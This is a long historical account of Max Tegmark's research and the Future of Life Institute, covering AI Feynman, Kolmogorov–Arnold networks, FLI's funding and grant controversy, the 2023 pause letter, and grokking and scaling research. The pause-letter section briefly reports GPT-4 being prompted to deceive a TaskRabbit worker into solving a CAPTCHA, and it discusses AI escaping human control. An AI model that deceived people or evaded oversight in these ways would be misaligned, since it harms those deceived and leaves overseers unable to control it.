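Udrescu and Tegmark took 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, a famous set of textbooks, and generated a table of 100,000 rows for each. AI Feynman found all 100 equations. Eureqa, a commercial program they considered the best available, found 71, although the paper's conclusions give 68, apparently by mistake. Eureqa uses a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines a population of candidate formulas and keeps those that fit best.

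The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the two had adjusted their program while working on those 100 equations. They acknowledged this and ran a fairer test, freezing the program's settings before choosing 20 harder equations from graduate textbooks. AI Feynman solved 18 and Eureqa solved 3. A brute-force search would have needed about two years to solve one of the two equations AI Feynman missed, and about 100 times the age of the universe to solve the other.

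In a further test, on an existing collection of formulas that mostly combine functions arbitrarily, AI Feynman solved 66.7 percent and Eureqa 48.9 percent. AI Feynman's lead was much smaller here because arbitrary formulas rarely have the symmetries that it looks for. The method depends on the 2016 argument that the formulas that describe the world are unusually simple.

Tegmark likes to say that the program does in an hour what took Johannes Kepler four years, and on the Lex Fridman Podcast he compared it to Kepler staring at data on Mars until he saw an ellipse. The comparison is unfair to Kepler. The program started with a table that had a column for each variable in the correct formula, and Udrescu and Tegmark had calculated the distances from that formula. Kepler had imperfect observations of Mars from a moving Earth, and first had to work out which variables to use.

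The program also does poorly with imperfect observations. When Udrescu and Tegmark added random errors to the results, it still found most of the equations with errors of 0.01 percent of the typical value, and almost half with errors of 1 percent. It found Newton's law with all nine inputs only when the errors were no larger than 0.001 percent, a precision few sciences achieve. Errors affect the hardest formulas most because finding them requires the neural network, which adds its own errors.

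Independent researchers have since tried the program on historical astronomy. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) applied it to the Moon, whose speed varies along its elliptical orbit. Earlier work had recovered the orbit of Mars from Kepler's Rudolphine tables. In both cases the researchers built some knowledge of physics into the search. They concluded that symbolic regression still depends on experts to prepare the data, above all to choose the coordinates, and that it has trouble telling a basic law from noise and small disturbances. Tegmark had conceded something similar about the bouncing ball.

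*A Comparison of Recent Algorithms for Symbolic Regression to Genetic Programming* (2024) notes that SRBench, a shared benchmark for symbolic regression software, includes AI Feynman. Udrescu, Tegmark and four colleagues released a second version in 2020 that returns a series of formulas, from simple and rough to complicated and accurate, instead of a single one. This approach suits noisy data and can also find useful approximations. In his 2020 talk, Tegmark showed the program's candidates for the kinetic energy of a fast-moving object. One of them was ½mv², the approximation taught in high school, which the program had not been given.

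By 2026, AI Feynman is one tool among many. *Machine Learning Unveils Finite-volume Energy Shifts in Three-body System* (2026), a physics paper from August, cites the second version alongside newer software, including a method that searches only formulas with consistent units. PySR, a popular free alternative, evolves formulas much as Eureqa did, so the approach that AI Feynman beat in 2019 is still in use. Udrescu and Tegmark partly anticipated this, writing that a combination of the two approaches would probably beat either one. Their collection of equations may last longer than their program. *SynPAT* (2025), a system that generates physical theories and matching data, still cites the collection. Most of the reuse is by physicists and specialists in symbolic regression, a small area of machine learning.

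### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

AI Feynman trains a black-box model and then experiments on it to find a formula. The group's next major paper, *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), instead proposed a network that people could read directly, and it reached a much wider audience. Ziming Liu was Tegmark's student, and Tegmark was the last of the eight authors. The design is called the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN, after two Soviet mathematicians.

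Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold had proved in the 1950s that any continuous function of several variables, on a bounded region, can be built from functions of one variable and addition:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σᵢ Φᵢ( Σⱼ φᵢⱼ(xⱼ) ),

where j runs from 1 to n and i runs from 1 to 2n + 1. Each φᵢⱼ bends a single input, the inner sum adds up the results, each Φᵢ bends one of those sums, and the outer sum adds everything together. A function of two inputs needs at most ten inner functions and five outer ones.

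For example, multiplying two positive numbers takes only three one-variable functions and one addition, because xy = exp(ln x + ln y). The logarithms of 3 and 4 are about 1.099 and 1.386, which add up to 2.485, and the exponential of 2.485 is about 12.

An ordinary network multiplies by a weight on each connection and applies the same fixed function at every unit. A KAN replaces each weight with a curve that training reshapes, and its units only add. The curves are splines, smooth chains of short polynomial pieces, so training can adjust one stretch without changing the rest. To multiply two positive numbers, for example, a KAN could learn logarithm curves on two connections into a unit and an exponential curve on the connection out of it. Someone who plots the three curves can recognize them and write down the formula.

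Researchers had considered using the theorem for neural networks decades earlier and mostly given up, because the one-variable functions it guarantees can be so jagged that no computer could learn them. Tomaso Poggio of MIT coauthored a 1989 paper subtitled "Kolmogorov's theorem is irrelevant". Liu and his coauthors stacked more layers than the theorem uses, which can turn jagged curves into smooth ones. They also revived the 2016 argument that most functions in science and daily life have a simple structure, and said that physicists care about typical cases more than the worst case.

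They backed it with a theorem of their own. Splines alone do badly with many inputs, because a grid with ten intervals for each of ten inputs has ten billion cells. Since a KAN fits only one-variable curves, its error can shrink in proportion to G⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾, where G is the number of intervals in each curve and k is the degree of the polynomial pieces. With the usual k = 3, doubling the intervals cuts the bound on the error by a factor of 16, however many inputs there are. But the theorem assumes that the function can be built from smooth one-variable curves in this way. The constant in the bound also depends on how the function is represented, and so on the number of inputs. They left that dependence for later work.

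"KAN: Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks" reported that KANs fit functions as accurately as larger ordinary networks, or more so, and that their accuracy improves faster with size. It also reported that people can easily inspect KANs and work with them, with examples from the mathematics of knots and the physics of disordered materials in which KANs helped to rediscover known laws. The paper limited these claims to small scientific tasks. The excitement that followed came from its broader suggestion that KANs are promising alternatives to ordinary layers, which hold most of the parameters in today's language models.

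### The rush of follow-ups and the fair comparisons

The paper came out at the end of April 2024, and other researchers started publishing variants within two weeks. *KAN we improve on HEP classification tasks?* (2024), a trial on particle physics data that August, cites more than a dozen follow-ups from May to July alone, for time series, graphs, satellite images and other data. By November, *A Survey on Kolmogorov-Arnold Network* (2024) covered quantum versions and a model for detecting heart disease. Nothing else from Tegmark's group had spread through machine learning like this, partly because the design was so easy to build on. Researchers could replace the splines with another family of curves, or put KAN layers into an existing model, and have a paper in a few weeks, so the number of follow-ups is better evidence of interest than of value.

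Later tests were less favorable to KANs. In *KAN or MLP* (2024), Yu, Yu and Wang of the National University of Singapore objected that earlier studies had compared KANs with ordinary networks that differed in size or amount of computation. They trained both kinds on a range of tasks, giving them either the same number of parameters or the same amount of arithmetic.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Tables of data (8 datasets) | Ordinary networks better on 6, a KAN better on 1, about equal on 1 |
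| Images (8 datasets) | Ordinary networks better on all 8 |
| Sound (2 datasets) | Ordinary networks better on both |
| Text (2 datasets) | Ordinary networks better on 1, no consistent winner on the other |
| Fitting formulas (8 functions), same number of parameters | KANs better on 7 |
| Fitting formulas (8 functions), same amount of arithmetic | About equal: KANs better on 2, worse on 1 |

They then traced the KANs' advantage on formulas to the trainable curves. An ordinary network with spline curves in place of its usual fixed function matched or beat the KANs on all eight formulas, so putting a curve on every connection added nothing they could measure. On images, the splines barely helped either kind of network.

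Yu and his coauthors also checked a claim that KANs are better at learning new things without forgetting old ones. Liu and his coauthors had tested this on simple one-dimensional functions, while Yu's team trained networks on handwritten digits in three batches, first 0 to 2, then 3 to 5, then 6 to 9. After the last batch, a KAN with about 400,000 parameters identified 95 percent of the newest digits and none of the earlier ones. An ordinary network of the same size identified 88 percent of the newest digits, 65 percent of the second batch and 74 percent of the first.

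These networks were small and trained briefly, so they don't settle how KANs would perform at the scale of a language model. The computation required makes that hard to test. *PowerMLP* (2024) calculates that a KAN needs more than ten times as much arithmetic as an ordinary network with the same number of parameters. In *A preliminary study on continual learning in computer vision using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024), the KAN took more than 52.9 million operations, against about 1.63 million for the ordinary network. Companies that spend heavily on training would need a large gain in accuracy to accept the extra computation, and the fair comparisons found that KANs were less accurate on most tasks.

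The theoretical novelty of KANs has also shrunk. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) shows that KANs and ordinary networks (MLPs) are formally equivalent under mild assumptions, so each can represent anything the other can. Liu and his coauthors had themselves written that KANs are "nothing more than combinations of splines and MLPs". KANs still have a form that is easier to read and better suited to smooth formulas.

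### Where researchers use KANs now

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 mostly use KANs where those two properties matter. The practitioner's guide cites work on differential equations, quantum chemistry and battery heating. *Scientific Machine Learning with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) reviews their use in scientific computing, and its references include a KAN for outlining structures in medical images that appeared at one of the main AI conferences. Tegmark and Liu had already moved in this direction with their August 2024 follow-up, *KAN 2.0*, subtitled "Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks Meet Science". Some of the original enthusiasm remains. The full title of *Kolmogorov Arnold Networks and Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) includes the phrase "a paradigm shift in neural modelling".

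It is much harder to point to anything that KANs or AI Feynman have done for AI safety. Both work best when the answer is a formula with a few variables whose meanings are already known. Language models, the systems that worry Tegmark most, come with no such list of variables. As far as AI companies have disclosed, their leading models still use ordinary layers rather than KAN layers. To learn about those models, his group had to study networks that other people had already built.

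## 2021–2023: a large donation, a withdrawn grant and the letter asking for a pause

Elon Musk's $10 million paid for FLI's first grants. In 2021 the institute received a gift worth more than $600 million on paper. By the spring of 2023 it had also come close to funding a far-right newspaper and had asked the world's AI companies to pause training of their largest models.

### Vitalik Buterin's Shiba Inu tokens

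The donor was Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who cofounded the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The anonymous creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent him half of all the tokens as a publicity stunt. When the price rose sharply in the spring of 2021, he started giving the tokens away. FLI's share was valued at $665.8 million.

That figure is the number of tokens multiplied by the market price, not what a charity would get by selling them. In the same weeks Buterin gave an Indian Covid relief fund about 50 trillion Shiba Inu tokens and some ether, together worth over $1 billion. Kris Marszalek, who ran the exchange Crypto.com, told Fortune (2021) that the real amount was probably much lower, because there weren't enough buyers to absorb so many tokens without a panic. FLI had the same problem with the tokens it received.

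In July 2021 FLI announced a $25 million grant program with Buterin's money. Part of the program pays for fellowships in what FLI calls AI existential safety, meaning research on keeping AI from wiping out humanity or doing something comparably bad. Doctoral fellows get tuition and fees for up to five years, with a stipend of $40,000 a year at American, British and Canadian universities. Postdoctoral fellows get $80,000 a year. Both groups can claim up to $10,000 for expenses such as travel and computing.

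The five-year fellowships were long enough to train a researcher, unlike most of the 2015 grants. Early fellows included Erik Jones at Berkeley and Stephen Casper at MIT, who later led a 2023 survey of what can go wrong when companies train chatbots on human ratings. FLI chose them because they already wanted to work on AI safety, so the fellowships probably did more to keep them in the field than to bring them into it.

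FLI has spent the rest slowly. According to FLI's *Finances*, the gift serves in part as an endowment. FLI spent about $17 million in 2024 and gave 49 percent of that, roughly $8 million, to other organizations as grants. Its income from individual and new donors that year was $85,000, and the endowment covered the difference. Income was also low in 2023. InfluenceWatch, a website that tracks the funding of nonprofits, puts FLI's stated income for that year at $624,714, of which one person gave $600,000. At the 2024 rate of spending, $665.8 million would last nearly forty years even without investment returns. *Finances* doesn't give the amount left.

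The money makes FLI unusually independent. FLI accepts nothing from Big Tech or from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at almost any task. It also says that donors have no influence on its positions, except for Jaan Tallinn, who sits on the board. Tallinn led the first large investment round in the AI company Anthropic in 2021, so FLI is not entirely separate from the industry.

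Buterin's gift was unconditional, which left FLI independent of him too. In a March 2026 post he criticized the direction FLI had taken, and Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires* reported that he had warned of an "authoritarian" push on AI. He ended the post by praising an FLI-supported declaration about keeping humans in charge.

### The offer to Nya Dagbladet

On 13 January 2023, Expo, a Swedish magazine that investigates racism and the far right, published a letter that Tegmark had signed as FLI's president. It promised $100,000 to a foundation that the editors of Nya Dagbladet, a small online newspaper, were setting up to "promote independent journalism". FLI would pay once the foundation was registered. The letter was a public record because the editors had submitted it to a county authority in September 2022 to show that they had a backer.

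Expo described the newspaper as pro-Nazi and had good evidence. On Holocaust Remembrance Day in 2020, its editor-in-chief wrote an editorial accusing Jews of making false claims about mass murder. Before the 2022 election, another editor urged readers to vote for the Nordic Resistance Movement, a violent neo-Nazi group.

When Expo emailed Tegmark in mid-December, he replied that FLI had "not approved grants to any person or organization in Scandinavia". Expo then showed him his letter, and he stopped answering. His mother had died on the day Expo's questions arrived. Shortly before Christmas, a law firm wrote to Expo on FLI's behalf, saying that FLI had paid nothing and did not plan to.

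The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave its full account of the rejected grant in its *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023). FLI's grants go through seven steps. In the fourth, FLI tells an applicant that it intends to pay. The Nya Dagbladet foundation reached this step in August 2022 and asked for a formal letter. In the fifth step, a further check of the applicant, FLI found that the newspaper Nya Dagbladet endorsed "ethnopluralism", the doctrine that ethnic groups should live apart. FLI turned the foundation down in November, before offering it a binding contract.

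FLI is the only source for the claim that it said no before any journalist called, since the newspaper's editor told Expo's reporter to go to hell. The claim does fit the dates. The foundation was registered on 20 October, which met the condition in the letter, and FLI still had not paid by mid-December. But FLI had promised in the letter to transfer the money promptly after registration, which is hard to reconcile with a routine further check.

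FLI's explanation of the original mistake is less convincing. It wrote that the newspaper played down its extremism, and that FLI had classified it in a first screening as right-of-center and critical of the establishment. FLI had also liked the newspaper's opposition to stationing nuclear weapons in Sweden. But Tegmark grew up in Stockholm and was one of three people on FLI's grants team, and the 2020 editorial was on the newspaper's website. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum found the editorial within days.

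Expo also reported that Tegmark's brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, had written for the newspaper. Tegmark replied on the forum that the newspaper had never paid Shapiro, and FLI said the proposal requested no money for him. Tegmark told VICE World News that his brother was shocked by the revelations and would have nothing more to do with the newspaper.

The Future of Life Institute's first public reply made things worse. The institute complained about Expo's "clickbait title", pointed out that the Swedish government had also given the newspaper about $30,000, and said that it made no apologies for engaging with people across the political spectrum. In its full statement a few days later, it expressed deep regret and promised to check unfamiliar applicants more closely.

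Most of the documented reaction came from effective altruists rather than machine learning researchers. Several forum members condemned FLI, and some of them later apologized for assuming malice when the cause was carelessness. FLI does not seem to have lost its allies in machine learning over the affair, since Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell advised it on its most controversial project two months later.

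### What the letter asked for

OpenAI released GPT-4, the most capable language model then available, on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, though most of the press learned of it only around the 29th. FLI called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

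FLI's central reason was that labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. It asked whether people should let machines flood the world with propaganda, automate every job, including the fulfilling ones, build minds that might replace them, or risk losing control of civilization. FLI argued that unelected technology executives should not make such decisions. It also quoted OpenAI's recent statement that, at some point, labs might need independent review before training new systems and agreed limits on the growth of computing power. FLI agreed and said that point was "now".

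FLI asked the labs to use the six months to write shared safety rules, audited by outside experts, that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, governments were to speed up work on new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks for synthetic content, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. FLI did not ask anyone to stop AI research in general or to withdraw products already on sale.

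### Who signed, and what they meant by it

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the start. By 31 March, they included over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023). FLI's website now lists a total of 31,810.

FLI had counted AI and robotics researchers separately for the Asilomar principles of 2017, but it published no such count for the pause letter. A professor may teach any subject, so the totals don't measure the letter's support within machine learning. The signatories' names are better evidence of that support. FLI listed Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honor), first among the prominent signatories. Russell signed, as did John Hopfield, a physicist whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, and several researchers at DeepMind, including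 FLI cofounder Viktoriya Krakovna. The DeepMind researchers were criticizing the industry that employed them, so they risked more by signing than most others did.

The list of signatories was also unreliable at first. Someone leaked the letter before FLI was ready, and pranksters added false names. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had to say publicly that he had not signed it and disagreed with its premise. FLI then tightened its checks.

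Some of the real signatories disagreed with parts of the letter. Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, said he didn't think a six-month pause was the best idea. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus called the letter imperfect but right in spirit, and was more worried about propaganda than extinction. Musk signed and predicted that the leading developers would ignore it. Bengio endorsed the six-month pause at a press conference. FLI had written the text with advice from Bengio, Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, and the other signatories saw it only when asked to sign. Signing in 2023 meant more than signing in 2015, when almost any researcher could agree with the wording, but it still didn't necessarily mean that the signer wanted a pause.

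### Present harms

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people FLI had cited. To support its claim that AI poses profound risks, FLI listed a 2021 paper on the dangers of very large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written it, objected in public within days. They wrote that talk of powerful digital minds drew attention away from the harm companies were already causing by exploiting workers, taking data without permission, filling the internet with synthetic text and concentrating power in a few hands. Mitchell said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". They wanted companies to disclose their training data and to answer for what their products did.

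FLI replied that the two concerns were compatible. It listed discrimination, misinformation and the effects on labor as harms it took seriously, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for action by the US Federal Trade Commission. Tegmark told Reuters that citing a paper for one sentence did not mean its authors endorsed the whole letter.

This answers the charge of indifference, but the critics also had a point about the pause. If every lab had complied, GPT-4 and everything weaker would have stayed on the market, and the harms on Mitchell's list would have continued. The letter's proposals to governments, especially those on liability and auditing, would have done more to address her concerns, but the press and most readers focused on the pause.

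### Speculative risks

Other researchers thought FLI was worried about something that did not exist. LeCun argued that language models lacked basic abilities such as planning, and that nobody could yet say how to make human-level AI safe because nobody knew how to build it. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor said the letter mixed real problems with science fiction and added to the hype companies used to sell their products.

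FLI conceded that it might be wrong about AGI, but argued that the consequences would be profound if it was right. It also gave examples of risks that did not depend on AGI. In 2022 researchers had shown that a program for designing medicines could propose chemical weapons instead. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 described how testers had prompted the model into tricking a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out.

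Both examples involved people directing a system to do something harmful, so they support concern about misuse better than concern about a system that escapes control. LeCun was right that in March 2023 the case for worrying about systems escaping control rested mostly on argument. But his confident claims about what such systems could not do were no better supported, and the abilities of later models have counted against them.

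### Six months

Many people who shared FLI's worries still thought the pause was a bad idea. Scott Aaronson, the critic of Tegmark's mathematical universe, was by then on leave to work on safety at OpenAI. He asked why the pause should last six months instead of six weeks or six years, and how anyone would know when it was safe to resume. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google that spring to speak freely about the dangers, called a pause "utterly unrealistic". Andrew Ng said that only governments could stop every team from building larger models, and that letting them halt a technology they didn't understand would set a terrible precedent. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute refused to sign because he wanted an indefinite worldwide shutdown instead.

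FLI answered several of these points. It argued that the pause didn't have to bind everyone, because only a handful of companies could train such models, and that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. It cited the precedent of biologists who had halted some of their experiments before the 1975 meeting at Asilomar. It admitted that the work on governance would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and hoped that a pause would create the political will for it.

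The precedent is weaker than it looks because the biologists were pausing their own experiments, in a field that depended largely on public money, whereas FLI was asking companies to stop while their competitors might not. FLI suggested defining "more powerful" by the amount of computation used in training, which is a sensible proxy, but OpenAI had kept GPT-4's figure secret, so outsiders had no exact threshold to check a company against. Verifying a pause would also have required the kind of monitoring that FLI wanted governments to build during the pause.

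### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, Tegmark and Bengio took part in a Toronto event of the Munk Debates, a Canadian series. They argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Their opponents were LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who is not related to Margaret Mitchell.

Tegmark and Bengio argued that machines smarter than people might arrive soon, and that people could then lose control of them or use them to do enormous damage. LeCun replied that engineers would build in safe goals as they went, as they had with aircraft. Mitchell objected that many stories of catastrophe require a machine smart enough to defeat humanity but too stupid to understand what people meant by its instructions. This is a good reply to the cruder stories, but it doesn't address a machine that understands what people want and has been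 trained to pursue something else, or a person who wants to do damage.

Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion, which Tegmark argued for, and afterwards 64 percent did. LeCun and Mitchell won because the organizers award victory to the side that gains votes. A three-point shift among people who bought tickets to hear about AI is weak evidence for either side, and it doesn't measure what researchers think.

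Bengio's presence on the stage matters more for judging influence. He had missed the 2015 conference, attended Asilomar in 2017, and by 2023 was FLI's most important ally in the field. But he has said he changed his mind mainly because ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was far more capable than he had expected. FLI gave him a place to act on his worry but probably did less to cause it.

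### What the companies did

No company announced a pause in response to the letter. In April 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. So during part of the proposed pause, OpenAI may have done what FLI asked, for its own reasons.

Google didn't pause. It merged its two main AI laboratories in April and announced in May that it was training a new model, Gemini. When it released Gemini in December, it claimed that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Anthropic and Meta released new models in July, but these weren't generally considered stronger than GPT-4, so releasing them didn't clearly go against the letter. Musk founded a new AI company, xAI, and announced it in July, less than four months after signing the letter.

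The companies did accept some of the letter's other demands, in a weaker form. On 21 July seven of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, voluntarily promised the White House that independent experts would test their most powerful new models before release. In September Anthropic published a policy under which it would stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. Governments and the companies' own staff had been working on such ideas for some time, and nothing in either text connects the measures to FLI.

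Tegmark told The Guardian that September that many executives had privately wanted a pause but felt unable to stop alone while racing one another. This fits what Google and Musk did, though executives have good reason to tell a campaigner that they agree with him. Tegmark was more encouraged by politicians, who had begun holding hearings on AI and were preparing an international summit on its safety in Britain. OpenAI did halt some of its training in 2026, but in response to what its own systems had done.

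## 2022–2023: explaining delayed learning and scaling laws

In its March 2023 letter, FLI said that nobody could understand or predict the largest AI systems. Tegmark's students were already working on a small version of that problem. In 2022 they studied grokking, in which a small network first memorizes its training examples and only much later starts to answer unseen ones correctly. In March 2023 they published a theory of why networks improve steadily as they grow, even though particular abilities can appear suddenly.

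### The discovery of grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), not Tegmark's group, discovered grokking in work at OpenAI, which they reported in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to complete tables of arithmetic in which the numbers wrap around, as on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. The network received each number as a meaningless symbol, so it had to learn how the numbers were related from the examples alone.

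Researchers trained one network on half of a division table for 97 numbers. It got nearly all of those examples right within 1,000 training steps, but it made almost no progress on the other half until about step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to master it. Most practitioners expect only small improvements once a network has memorized its data, and many would have stopped the run long before then.

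Power and her coauthors also found that when the network saw only 25 to 30 percent of a table, removing one more percent of the data lengthened the typical wait by 40 to 50 percent. Weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the data the network needed. When the researchers plotted what some of the successful networks had learned, the numbers lay in a circle.

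### A physicist's theory of the delay

Four months later, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues tried to explain the delay in *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022). Ziming Liu, who later led the work on KANs, wrote it with Tegmark, Eric Michaud and three other MIT physicists. They began with ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, which gives 55 different addition problems. Their network assigned each number a position, or embedding, a short list of values that training adjusts. It added the positions of the two numbers and passed the result to its decoder, which produced the answer.

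Suppose the network has learned that 6 + 8 = 14. If the positions of 5 and 9 add up to the same point as the positions of 6 and 8, the decoder will also answer 14 for 5 + 9, even if it has never seen that sum. So the network can generalize if its positions satisfy enough equations of the form

E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈.

When two sums in the training data have the same answer, the network tends to move the positions of their numbers until the totals match. Each such pair adds an equation. With enough pairs, the only arrangement that satisfies every equation is a row of evenly spaced points, and the network then answers every unseen sum correctly.

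Physicists often study a complicated system through an effective theory, a simpler model that keeps only the quantities that matter. Liu and his coauthors built one by leaving out the decoder and assuming that the positions move to reduce the mismatch in these equations. The theory predicted that the network would need about 40 percent of the sums to find the even spacing, and that it would find it sooner with more data. Real networks changed behavior at about the same percentage, but the predicted waiting times matched only roughly.

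They then trained a transformer on addition modulo 53, where sums wrap back to 0 after 52. While the network was only memorizing, a two-dimensional plot of its embeddings showed no pattern. When it began answering unseen sums perfectly, the plot showed a circle. Power's team had already seen such circles, and the new finding was that the circle appeared at the same time as the network began to generalize. Tegmark and his coauthors acknowledged that a two-dimensional plot can miss structure, so they couldn't prove that the network generalized only once it had found the right arrangement.

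They also drew a phase diagram, like the charts that show at which temperatures and pressures water is ice, liquid or steam. They varied the weight decay and the speed of training, and sorted the results into four phases.

| Phase | Over 90% right on training examples within 100,000 steps | Over 90% right on unseen examples within 100,000 steps | Delay between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
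| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorization | Yes | No | – |
| Confusion | No | No | – |

Grokking occurred at settings between those that led to comprehension and those that led to memorization, which suggested that it came from badly chosen settings. Randomly switching off enough of a transformer's units during training, a standard way to discourage memorization, removed the delay.

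### *Omnigrok* and the size of the weights

That October, *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) proposed a more general cause, the overall size of a network's weights. A network with large weights can fit its training examples in many ways, most of which fail on new examples. Solutions that generalize tend to have weights near a particular intermediate size. A network whose weights start too large therefore memorizes the training examples quickly, then stops learning from them because its training score is nearly perfect. After that, only weight decay changes the weights, slowly shrinking them toward the size at which the network can generalize.

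If the weights start at size w₀, the right size is w_c, and the strength of the decay is γ, the wait is about

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / γ.

Halving the weight decay should double the delay before a network generalizes. This relationship held across a roughly hundredfold range for addition with 113 numbers, and over a narrower range for handwritten digits.

The three also produced grokking in networks that recognized handwritten digits, judged film reviews and predicted a property of molecules, by starting with oversized weights and using little data. For the digits, they used 1,000 images instead of the usual 60,000. They removed grokking from the arithmetic task by holding the weights at a fixed, smaller size, and accuracy on seen and unseen sums then rose almost together.

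This is good evidence that weight size controls the delay, since the researchers changed it deliberately and the delay changed as predicted. But they conceded that producing grokking with oversized weights "seems a bit artificial", and the oversized weights don't explain why arithmetic networks grok with ordinary starting weights. They attributed this to the embeddings. Raw images of digits are already easy to tell apart, but a network can't generalize on sums of meaningless symbols until it arranges the symbols well. They had not seen clear grokking in large language models.

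### What the network was building

Neel Nanda, then an independent researcher, and four colleagues studied the same puzzle by examining how a network worked internally. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), they trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums of two numbers in arithmetic that wraps around at 113. It memorized the training sums quickly and generalized to the rest after around 10,000 passes through the training data.

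The network had learned to add by rotation. It turns each number into an angle, as if on a dial with 113 marks, and combines the angles with the school formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. It then scores every possible answer c by adding up terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for five values of k. At the right answer every cosine equals 1. At other answers the terms partly cancel, so the right one stands out. When Nanda's team erased those five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance. When they erased the other 95 percent of frequencies, it improved slightly.

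Knowing the algorithm, they could measure how much of it the network had built at each point in training. The network first memorized the answers, then gradually built the rotation method while still relying on memory. Accuracy jumped in the last stage, when the new method was already in place and weight decay removed the memorized answers.

The two accounts complement each other, since Liu's theory predicts how long the delay lasts and Nanda's analysis explains what happens during it. Nanda's account is more complete for one network, while *Omnigrok* covers more kinds of data. Nanda and colleagues cited the phase diagrams, and Liu and colleagues used Nanda's setup for their transformer experiments.

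### The quantization model of scaling

Larger networks trained on more data make smaller errors. Their loss, a penalty for bad predictions, falls predictably as a power of the network's size. Yet particular abilities, such as arithmetic, sometimes seem to appear suddenly at a certain size. Michaud, Liu, Girit and Tegmark tried to explain both patterns in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023).

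They assumed that prediction depends on a long list of separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they named quanta after Max Planck's packets of energy. A network either has a quantum or lacks it. It learns the most useful quanta first, and the frequency with which predictions use them follows a power law, so that skill k is needed in a share of cases

pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1).

Suppose a prediction costs b before the network has learned the skill it needs, and a lower amount, a, afterwards. Once the network has the first n skills, its average loss is above the minimum by

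(b − a) Σ pₖ, summed over k > n, ∝ ∫ₙ^∞ k^−(α+1) dk = n^−α/α.

With α = 1, the skills are used in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The terms after the tenth add up to 0.095 and those after the twentieth to 0.049, so doubling the number of learned skills roughly halves the remaining loss. The model learns each skill in a jump, but the average over thousands of small jumps looks smooth.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its parameter count N, and the remaining loss falls as N^(−α). A network learns a skill only after training on some minimum number of examples that use it, so rare skills need a much larger dataset. The loss then falls as D^(−α/(α+1)) for D examples. With α = 1, halving the remaining loss takes twice as many parameters or four times as much data.

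Marcus Hutter had already derived the data law in 2021 from a similar list of features. Michaud and his coauthors added the law for network size and tried to find the quanta in real networks.

### Testing it on language models

They first built an artificial task to fit the theory. It had 500 small puzzles, and in each the network had to tell whether the number of ones among three particular digits was odd or even. The frequencies of the puzzles followed a power law. The networks learned individual puzzles abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. Even on this task, some measurements didn't match the theory. With α = 0.4, the loss should have fallen with training time at an exponent of 0.29, but they measured 0.45.

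For language they used Pythia, a family of open models from the nonprofit EleutherAI. Across six models the loss fell with size at an exponent of 0.083, so doubling a model's size cuts its loss by less than 6 percent. They left out a seventh, the largest, because it didn't fit the trend. On some words the loss dropped sharply at one size, as the theory requires for a word that depends on a single skill. On most words it fell at several sizes. They explained this by supposing that most words need several skills, but one would also expect gradual improvement if there were no separate skills.

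In the most direct test, they tried to count the skills. For 10,000 words that the smallest model predicted confidently, they calculated how each word would have changed the model's parameters in training, and grouped words that would have changed them in similar ways. Many groups made sense, such as one containing continuations of numbered sequences. If each group is one skill, or quantum, a log-log plot of group size against rank should have a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

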